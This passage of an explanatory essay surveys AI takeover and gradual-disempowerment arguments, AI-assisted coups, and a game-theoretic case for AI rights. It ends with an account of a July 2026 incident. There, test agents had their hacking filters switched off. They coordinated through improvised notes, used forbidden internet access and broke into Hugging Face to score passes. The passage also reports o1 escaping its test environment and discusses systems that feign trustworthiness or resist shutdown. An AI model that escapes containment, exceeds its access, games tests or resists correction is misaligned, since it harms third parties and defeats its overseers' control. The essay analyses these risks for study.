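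Internally, these products look more like Drexler's scheme. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, customers could start many tasks at once. Each task ran in its own isolated environment with a copy of the customer's code, and the customer could review the result before using it. The next month Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several others, which search at the same time and report back. The agents are copies of the same few models, but each has an assignment and normally stops working when it is finished.

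The similarity is weaker for specialisation, because one general-purpose language model can act as the designer, the critic or the coordinator, depending on its instructions. Drexler has acknowledged that language models are very different from anything he had anticipated, though he thinks his abstract model still fits. He was still predicting specialisation in June 2025, when he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role". The difference matters for safety because Drexler's checks depend on reviewers that fail in different ways, and three copies of one model may all miss the same fault in a design.

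Small tasks haven't always kept agents within their limits either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The training pressure Drexler described would not have prevented this. He had argued that training would remove behaviour unrelated to the task because it wastes computing power, but the escape got round an obstacle to finishing the task. The model also didn't need a lasting goal of its own to do this, because the task it had been given was enough.

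Drexler's later "open agency" model gives agents a clearer place. Some AI systems produce varied proposals, others criticise them, and agents carry out the plan that people choose. In planning a trip, for example, the agent's bounded task is to make the reservations. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 of his articles from two years, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". Another of his articles, which Henson (2025) forwarded to a mailing list, is titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. The title goes further than his 2019 report, which allowed that people might well build agents with open-ended goals.

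Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate species. Unlike Drexler, who thinks progress could be explosive, they expect AI's effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. People can limit that power through audits, monitoring and restricted permissions, without approving every step.

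Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story by arguing that a system would have to prove reliable on less important decisions long before anyone let it make important ones. Careful firms do this, but the requirement would not have stopped Skynet's makers, because their computers had already flown bombers perfectly.

Developers have so far reached very capable AI without relying on one agent that keeps its own goal from task to task, which supports Drexler's case against the first of the four assumptions. As Gwern predicted, they have not stopped at tools, and an assigned goal alone can lead an agent to exceed its limits. A customer could also turn a bounded agent into a lasting one with little new technology, by giving it memory, money and an instruction with no end date. In 2019 Drexler worried, for example, about somebody building an agent simply to make as much money as possible.

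## Losing control gradually, with no rebellion

Drexler's network of services has no single agent with a lasting goal. Some researchers think people could still lose control of such a world, without any attack or war, by handing more and more work to machines that do it better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and sets it aside, but several authors argue that it could end as badly as an uprising.

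### Christiano's whimper and bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes the two scenarios that Dylan Matthews later contrasted with *The Terminator*. In the first, machine learning tries many things and keeps what scores well, so it is best at goals that people can measure soon. A system that has to persuade a man to vote for a candidate can test different messages and count the results. It has no such results to count when it has to help him work out whether he *should* vote for her, because he may not know for years whether he chose well.

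For example, suppose a city scores its police AI on the number of crimes people report. At first the system catches burglars, which reduces reports. Then it learns that a longer complaint form reduces them just as well. The city notices and switches to a survey of how safe residents feel, and the system learns to reassure residents. Each fix works for a while, but eventually checking the measures takes more understanding than any official has. The city then gives that job to AI, and someone must choose how to score that AI too.

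Christiano expects people to get richer for much of this time, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind in wealth and military power. He calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

The second scenario adds AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps systems that perform well, and these would perform well because good work is a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them. Developers improve their systems in small steps, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to seek influence. But influence-seekers would be hard to remove once they existed, because they would have a reason to seem trustworthy if companies gave more responsibility to systems that did.

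These systems would go on being useful until people depended on automation too heavily to survive its general failure. According to *What failure looks like*, this failure, the "bang", would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when a few systems going wrong could set off many others. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order one day and it has no effect.

### Critch's production web

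In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story that begins with software for helping managers make profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, so they increasingly deal with one another. Together these companies, which Critch calls the production web, cover materials, construction, property, utilities and robot factories that can build almost anything, and they no longer need any outside company.

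The workers leave with generous retirement packages. The companies stop using banks because banks are slow, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. Board members begin to wonder whether their companies serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The companies then no longer need customers, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

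Critch retells the story with changes. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and survive, and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules attract the business. Every version ends the same way. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend much on who takes which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may even be easier to change the whole group's mind about the restaurant than one person's. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI would change little, because the pressure to compete would remain.

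Critch also wrote a fast version, in which factories that build more factories start to cover the Earth in the second year. He notes that grey goo is an even faster variant. But his factories spread because companies that build faster outcompete the rest.

### One great blow or many small ones

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) names the two kinds of story. The *decisive* hypothesis is that the existential danger lies in abrupt, large-scale events, as in the paperclip story. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

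Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part can spread to others, growing as it goes, and may push the whole system past a threshold. For example, a single failed power station can bring down an electrical grid.

Her main example is set in 2040, when fake videos and messages have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but the combination is worse because people who trust neither the news nor the government are harder to organise after an attack on the grid.

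This account connects existential risk with harms such as surveillance and manipulation, which many researchers treat as a separate subject. The last step needs the most support, because societies have recovered from wars and plagues that destroyed much of what they had.

### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why people might not recover this time. It argues that economies, cultures and states look after people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly and perhaps more importantly, because these institutions couldn't work without people. If AI replaces people in them, that second protection disappears. Nobody knows how well voting and buying would protect people on their own, because they have never had to.

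Wages account for about 60% of American output, and consumer spending for about 70%. People can buy coffee mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere, and companies gradually produce for whoever has it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and an extreme outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, for example by ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

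Kulveit and colleagues explain the danger to culture by treating ideas and customs as things that compete to spread. Some help the people who hold them and others spread at their expense, but an idea that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. An idea that AI systems could pass on to one another could survive without human followers.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations, later models learned from the posts, and a few lines of prompting can make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small. But people learned to distrust spam slowly, and AI could also make culture change faster, leaving them less time to learn what to distrust.

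States need people to pay taxes, obey laws and staff the government. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can apply a harsh law gently. AI could do these jobs without refusing, and could help a government predict and prevent protests. It might also draft laws so complicated that citizens couldn't understand them without AI.

A healthy institution might correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also flow the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway politicians and the public. Fixing a problem in one area can also move it to another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If it protects culture from harmful AI content, it gains the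 power to decide what people may say. And since AI is cheaper and faster than people in the economy, culture and government, all three may weaken at the same time.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

A simple example illustrates how a government's financial reasons for helping its citizens could fade. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them as wages, roughly the American share. The state takes 30% of all income. Every figure except the wage share is invented.

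| | Now | Some years later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share paid as wages | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 21 | 6 |
| Tax from other income | 12 | 39 | 114 |
| Total tax | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Extra tax from a training scheme that raises wages by 10% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

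If the training scheme costs 1 unit, it pays for itself now and does even better some years later, but it loses money in the last column. A government that looked only at its accounts would cancel the scheme once total wages fell below about 33. Strikes also become less effective. A general strike today would stop most production and cost the state most of its revenue while it lasted. Much later, if the automated companies carried on working, a strike would cost the state 5% of its revenue.

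By then the state is four times as rich, so it can afford the scheme more easily but no longer profits from it. Whether citizens get their training then depends on votes, laws and the conscience of officials.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, one that lives on oil or similar income and so needs less from its citizens. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in the source of a government's income. But oil didn't replace Norway's police, soldiers and civil servants, as AI might.

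### Losing control without anyone gaining it

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and achieve them reliably. Under this definition, a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because luck isn't reliable, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

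Their definition leads to four requirements, which a court can illustrate. Suppose the court wants to decide every case correctly within a year.

- **Setting goals.** The judges must be able to choose this goal, and to change it if circumstances change.
- **A working control loop.** They must be able to find out what happened, make a decision and act on it, as often as necessary.
- **Requisite variety.** The court must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication.
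- **Goal alignment.** The people and systems that work for the court must have goals that fit the court's own.

Now suppose that people start sending in fake recordings made with AI. The court's experts can check 40 recordings a week, and 400 arrive. The judges still have the same goal and the experts are honest, but the court no longer has the capacity to check all the recordings, and soon it can't find out what happened either. The court has lost control of its cases even though no AI has taken control of them and the programs that made the recordings have no aims concerning the court.

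With this definition, Chin and colleagues can explain how people might lose control even if every machine does what its owner asks. They accept that it also makes loss of control very common. A farmer whose crop fails has lost some control, and so has a passenger whose train is late. The definition alone can't separate an inconvenience from a catastrophe, so they ask in each case who has lost control, and at what level. A country may still govern itself well even if one of its courts can't keep to its schedule.

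### Would loyal machines raise the alarm?

Readers of Critch's story objected that its machines must be misaligned in the ordinary way. They argued that an AI that really served a company's shareholders wouldn't let them starve. It would tell the board what was coming and work hard to secure food and water. If that is right, solving the alignment problem for one AI and its owner would also solve most of this problem.

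Critch replied that the board may have told its AI to stop checking with it. A board might do this to earn more. Suppose two rival shipping companies each earn 10 a year as long as both boards review their AI's big decisions. If only one board drops its reviews, its AI moves faster and its company earns 12, while the other earns 6. If both drop them, competition gets harder and each earns 8. An honest AI would have to tell either board that it will earn more without reviews, whatever its rival does. The AI could add that the board will understand less and less of its own business, and the board might believe all of this and still drop the reviews.

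Both companies would be better off if they agreed to keep the reviews, and loyal AI systems could help them negotiate the agreement and check that both sides complied. Critch agrees that success would look like this kind of bargain, but he doubts that companies and countries are on course to reach one. Competition law can also make it harder for rivals to reach agreements.

The critics also argue that a rich automated economy could look after people at little cost to any company. Critch accepts this for the long run, but he thinks that early in the race, companies that ignore human values could gain enough of an advantage to win. Much of the disagreement depends on how large that advantage would be, which nobody knows.

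### Owners, voters and strikers

Shareholders could in principle order their companies to change course, but Christiano imagines investors whose advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world when it isn't. Ownership may not be enough to keep power in any case. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano considered a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. He said that almost all of the "people" doing anything in that world would oppose a return to the old arrangement.

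Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such accounts far too passive. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI.

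Jedlička expects society to divide into people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost their work or independence to it. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*. He also expects countries to develop differently. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, for example, and China's government might tightly control how people use AI.

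Jedlička is right that the gradual accounts pay too little attention to resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to explain how a government with AI could prevent it. But Jedlička's own examples are not very encouraging, since he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking often didn't last long.

The timing of resistance may matter more than its strength. In the middle column of the table, workers still provide 35% of the state's revenue, but their total wages are higher than ever. In a simple economic model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that happened, most people would have little reason to resist while they still had the power to. Those who had already lost their jobs might act sooner, and Jedlička points out that many of them would be skilled professionals who could organise well.

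Governments could also act before anyone goes on strike. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to support people, and building AI delegates to represent ordinary citizens in fast negotiations. But most limits on AI reduce profits somewhat, so companies are tempted to get round them and countries that don't adopt them gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. Europe's protections would face the same pressure unless enough other countries adopted similar ones.

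### How a slow loss could end suddenly

Several of these gradual accounts include a sudden event: a bang in Christiano's, a trigger in Kasirzadeh's and an upheaval in Jedlička's. In the first two, people can no longer recover by the time it happens, so preventing one trigger might only postpone the collapse until the next one.

In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two hostile countries use AI to watch for attacks, and each promises to destroy the other if it detects one. A malfunction in one detection system is enough to start a war that kills everyone. In one version the system retaliates by itself, and in the other people give the order because the system reports an attack and they have no other source of information.

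Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any sudden event. People might live for a long time with enough food and entertainment but no influence. Extinction could follow, because if people contributed nothing to the economy, there would be no economic reason to leave them the land and energy they need. A gradual loss of control would also make a sudden takeover like Sable's easier, since people would already have handed the factories and armies over to AI.

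### How anyone could tell

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of output that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. The workers' share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be important evidence that people were losing control. It wouldn't be proof, because people with no wages might still own the companies and control the government. Kulveit and colleagues leave finding the thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover their influence to future research.

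Economic growth, cheap goods, falling crime and even rising wages would not refute the theory, much as neither fast nor slow progress would refute the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its claim about governments is easier to test. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become less responsive as they depend less on their citizens' work. If countries differ as much as Jedlička expects, researchers could compare them. If AI did most of the work in a country for decades and voters could still change the government and its policies, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

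In a 2024 estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over the Earth and die out as a result, with the last survivors most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's personal judgement, but waiting to see whether he is right could leave it too late to prevent that outcome.

### Which of the four assumptions remain

Most of these accounts don't depend on a single agent with its own goals. Christiano's first scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' argument can work even if no machine has goals of its own. Christiano's second scenario requires systems that seek influence, but it involves many of them, and they may compete with one another.

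Gradual loss of control also largely lacks the opposing sides of humans and machines. Shareholders, retired workers and governments all gain from automation for a while, and some people might use it to seize power for themselves. A sudden break may not happen, and if it does, it comes at the end of a long decline.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions still assumes that machines no longer need people, and it depends on this assumption more than the Skynet story does. Skynet can start its war while people still run the power stations. The argument about institutions applies fully only when the economy, the police and the army can all work without people. No single machine has to feed, repair and copy itself, as grey goo does, because thousands of companies can do this for one another. Until machines can do all this work, anyone whose job they can't do can still refuse, like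 the broker who can cut off the share-buying program. In Critch's story, people give up those jobs one after another in exchange for a good pension.

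## Are people and machines two opposed sides?

The idea that people and machines are two opposed sides assumes both that people share a side and that their interests must clash with the machine's. The first assumption is doubtful even in *The Terminator*, where Americans built Skynet to use against other people. In Critch's story, it is hard to say which side the workers and shareholders are on, because they gain for a while from the automation that takes away their influence.

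### Machines that obey the wrong person

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country. This could happen without the AI rebelling, since it would only have to follow the plotters' instructions.

Coups have always needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991 the plotters in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in the streets. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because some of their forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If AI systems do the work of 18 of them, only two officers have to keep quiet,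 and the chance rises to 81%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup, which plotters could combine. A head of state or a general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. Somebody inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. The army and the ministries could then start using that model, and it might pass on its loyalty to the models it helps to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before others caught up.

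If better alignment only meant that a system did what its operator wanted, it would make this worse. A general would hesitate to stage a coup with drones that obey nine orders out of ten, because disobeying the tenth might expose him. Perfectly obedient drones would remove that worry. The first route is the most distant, since no country yet has an army that could do without soldiers, but a hidden loyalty could spread through a government's software much earlier.

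One proposed remedy is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. A drone that refuses a general's order to fire on parliament can still let people switch it off, so it need not be like Skynet even though it disobeys its owner. The harder problem is that the general could have the drone retrained, so the remedy also needs people outside his command who would notice the retraining.

A human coup that relies on AI could also make it easier for the AI itself to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons, and they couldn't easily ask outsiders to check those systems without revealing the plot. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, it would already control an army, and very few people would be monitoring the AI.

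### Harm that nobody plotted

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 article for the website Lawfare that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when someone acts maliciously or a system fails. They added a third category, *structural risk*, in which a technology changes people's situation and therefore what it makes sense for them to do.

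Nuclear deterrence is one of their examples. A country with missiles on submarines has little reason to fire first, because it expects some of the submarines to survive an attack. If a rival's AI became good enough at finding submarines, the country might fear losing them all and be quicker to launch in a crisis. The tracking software would be working as its designers intended, and the rival might want it only for defence. Critch's production web is also a structural risk, but it involves companies instead of countries.

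Making the tracking software more reliable would increase this danger, since the fear comes from how well the software works. The two countries would have to reduce the danger themselves, for example by agreeing not to track each other's submarines in certain waters, though such a promise would be hard to check.

### Is the company the real maximiser?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people who fear a runaway machine are really describing a company. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this without considering whether it was a good idea. He calls the missing ability insight, and says we already live among machines that lack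 it, namely corporations. The people who run them may have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

Chiang concludes that technology billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, excerpted in the blog post *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he applied the off-switch argument to the economy. He argued that capitalism "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off", and that AI is dangerous insofar as it makes capitalism more powerful.

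The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that companies and superintelligent machines would be alike in some ways. Like the paperclip maximiser, a company may know what people value without acting on it. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But Alexander objects to using the likeness as evidence that AI is safe. He points out that a fusion power plant resembles a star, yet nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible.

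Alexander also rejects the claim that people who fear superintelligence are projecting their own faults onto it. The worry came from Yudkowsky and from Bostrom in Oxford, and technology billionaires took it up later. Besides, a critic can find such a resemblance between almost any fear and the people who hold it. For example, Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and Hollywood has a problem with sexual harassment, but the harassment has no bearing on whether the climate is warming.

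Several readers commented under the essay that Chiang was writing about capitalism and didn't need to prove that AI is safe. If capitalism is dangerous because it resembles a runaway machine, the resemblance can hardly show that runaway machines are harmless. Another reader pointed out that companies seeking profit are the most likely builders of a dangerous AI, so their incentives affect which machine gets built and how carefully. This seems the best use of Chiang's argument. It gives us a reason to look at what an AI's owner wants, though it doesn't establish whether the AI would resist its owner.

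The comparison also leaves out the people inside a company, who can resign, talk to journalists or go to prison. A company that replaced them with AI would be more like the machine in Musk's example.

Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) tries to separate the two. It treats flattery and false confidence in AI models as problems with the technology, and it treats who pays for electricity and whether publishers lose income as problems of incentives. The boundary is blurry, because developers, as the essay says, choose to train models that please users, and pleasing users is also good for business.

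### Why each side might attack first

Even if people did form a single side, their interests might not have to clash with an AI's. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take up this possibility. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals at least partly different from ours, and are powerful enough that a fight with people could go either way. They treat people as one player and AI systems as another, and give each a choice between attacking and leaving the other alone. The numbers stand for how much of what it wants each player gets:

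| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Even switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by people, because either would stop it from achieving its goal. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Both players have reason to be thorough, since an enemy that is only partly defeated can strike back.

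If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the order of the figures matters. That order rests on the assumptions that a winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that striking is better than waiting to be struck. Salib and Goldstein concede that other games might fit the situation. Peace is easier to reach in some of these games.

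They think today's law gives both sides reasons to fight. An AI system is its owner's property, and a company that can replace a partly misaligned system with a better one will want to. If the system resists, the police and the courts will support the company. The company benefits from the shutdown, while everyone who might help the company shares the risk of retaliation. Threatening the AI with punishment would add no further deterrent, because it already expects to be deleted.

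### What a contract would change

Salib and Goldstein show that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would work only with suitable payoffs. Suppose the right limits how badly people can treat an AI that obeys them, so that it gets 1,500 while people get 3,500. The AI then gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. The arrangement would fail, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to accept it. The AI might also expect people to withdraw the right as soon as it became inconvenient.

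Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights. A mutual promise never to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small bargain in which, for example, the AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

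Without a contract, whoever delivers first in such a bargain risks getting nothing back, so nobody trades and each side keeps something worth 1. With an enforceable contract, each gets 3. That is far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both do better by keeping the peace.

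This calculation gives distant exchanges the same weight as today's. Discounting later gains can prevent trade from ever catching up, although Salib and Goldstein say it would in general only mean that more exchanges were needed. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. For peace to be worth more than 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange. With daily exchanges, that limit is about 20% a year, and a patient trader could discount by less than that. With one exchange a year, a 0.06% annual chance that the arrangement would break down would be enough to make attacking the better choice.

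Contracts also leave a second stable outcome in place. An AI that expects people to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Suppose it thinks people will trade with probability *p*, and that lasting trade would be worth *V*. Trading is the better choice if

*p* × *V* > *p* × 5,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000.

If *V* is 6,000, the AI has to think peace is more likely than not, but if *V* is 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. The law can therefore make peace possible, but each side has to believe that the other will choose it.

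Evidence from human conflicts partly supports the proposal. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. And in all these cases, neither group could easily do without the other's people, whereas a very capable machine may be able to.

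### When one side is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, though they use the term very broadly. People can switch off a weak system. A system strong enough to be sure of winning might need nothing from people and have no reason to bargain.

They think trade could last long after AI surpassed people at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant anyway, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to repair its computers, so it could use all its computing power for the search.

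Whether people and machines are opposed depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can profitably hire people, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI covering the Earth with factories would eventually run short of both land and energy.

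Comparative advantage also guarantees only that both sides gain from a trade, and people's wages could still be too low to live on. After the tractor was invented, horses could still pull carts, but for most farm work they were no longer worth the cost of their feed. People would be safer than horses if they kept their land and savings, and the proposal's property rights would cover people too. But those rights would protect people only if machines able to take the land preferred to pay rent for it.

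In the payoff table, the winner of a fight gets a fixed 5,000, while trade keeps adding to the total forever. But a machine that could run mines and factories by itself would also keep producing after it won. Trade would then have to be worth more to the machine than everything it could ever make with the resources it had taken. That is most likely while the machine still depends on people, so the contract argument is strongest where the fourth assumption fails.

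Salib and Goldstein think an AI should have no right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its abilities private. Each of these could make the AI much stronger before people noticed, which would widen the gap in power between them.

### Does an AI want to be paid?

The proposal works only if an AI pursues its goals consistently and responds to incentives. But a payment is an incentive only for a system that will have a use for it later. A coding agent that stops when its task is finished has no reason to save up computing time. A system with a lasting goal would have a reason to, but Drexler advised against building one.

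It is also unclear who the other party to the contract would be. A company can run thousands of copies of one model and replace it a few months later. If one copy breaks a contract, a court would have to decide whether the others owe damages and whether the next version inherits the debt. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, though they suggest that identical copies able to coordinate might act as one.

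People don't act as one either. An AI with money and the right to sign contracts could trade with everyone, or it could help one country defeat another in return for more computers. This would benefit both parties and harm everyone else. Contracts might therefore give an AI a reason not to fight humanity as a whole, but no reason to stay out of conflicts between people. The AI's owners would also have to give up some of their property for everyone's safety, and they would have good commercial reasons to refuse.

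### A danger to every faction

There is a good case for seeing people and machines as two opposed sides. If a machine were misaligned and strong enough to defeat everyone, it would matter little who had built it. A general who sent it against his rivals would lose his own country too. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that differences between nations would quickly vanish if they faced a threat from another planet. The United States and the Soviet Union did something close to this during the Cold War, when they worked together to eradicate smallpox.

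Rivals can have reason to cooperate over AI if the danger they share is large enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 6 if neither builds a very powerful system. If only one builds it, that country gets 10 and the other gets 1, and if both do, they get 5 each. As long as both expect to control what they build, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that any such system destroys both countries, leaving them with nothing. The expected benefit of building alone is then 10 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 6 if *q* is above 40%. In that case, each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

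In this example, a country still gains nothing by holding back alone if the other is going to build anyway, because the danger will exist either way. A shared threat gives rivals a reason to make an agreement and check that both sides keep it, but only if both believe in the threat. Smallpox had been killing people for centuries, whereas a government may think its own AI is safe and only the other side's is dangerous. Leaders who expect to control the machine would still see it as a weapon against each other.

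### Where safeguards should point

If the main danger is a misaligned machine, developers should test its goals, limit what it can reach and make sure that people can switch it off. If the danger comes from the people who own it, these measures could all succeed and still leave a dictator with a reliable army. Chiang wants governments to supply the oversight that companies lack, but this works only if the government isn't itself planning a coup. Salib and Goldstein would change the legal relationship between people and machines, which would also take some power away from the owners.

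Some measures help with both dangers. Auditors who check an AI for hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive might also find a hidden goal that nobody put there. Detailed records of who gave an AI which orders would help investigators tell a coup from a malfunction.

Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Keeping the most capable system in a single guarded government laboratory would make it harder to steal and easier to switch off, but would also give whoever ran that government the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Sharing the system among several countries or companies would make a coup harder, but each additional copy could escape or be misused. A compromise would be to keep the system in one place, require approval for dangerous uses from, say, a court and a legislature as well as the president, and let any one of them block a use.

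## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the name "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI had given each agent a computer security puzzle, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to, to try to get a passing score.

### From the first note to the shutdown

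The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

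| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon find such notes and add their own. |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using this improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that it doesn't have to stop. |
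| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the messages. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents set up a new message board. |
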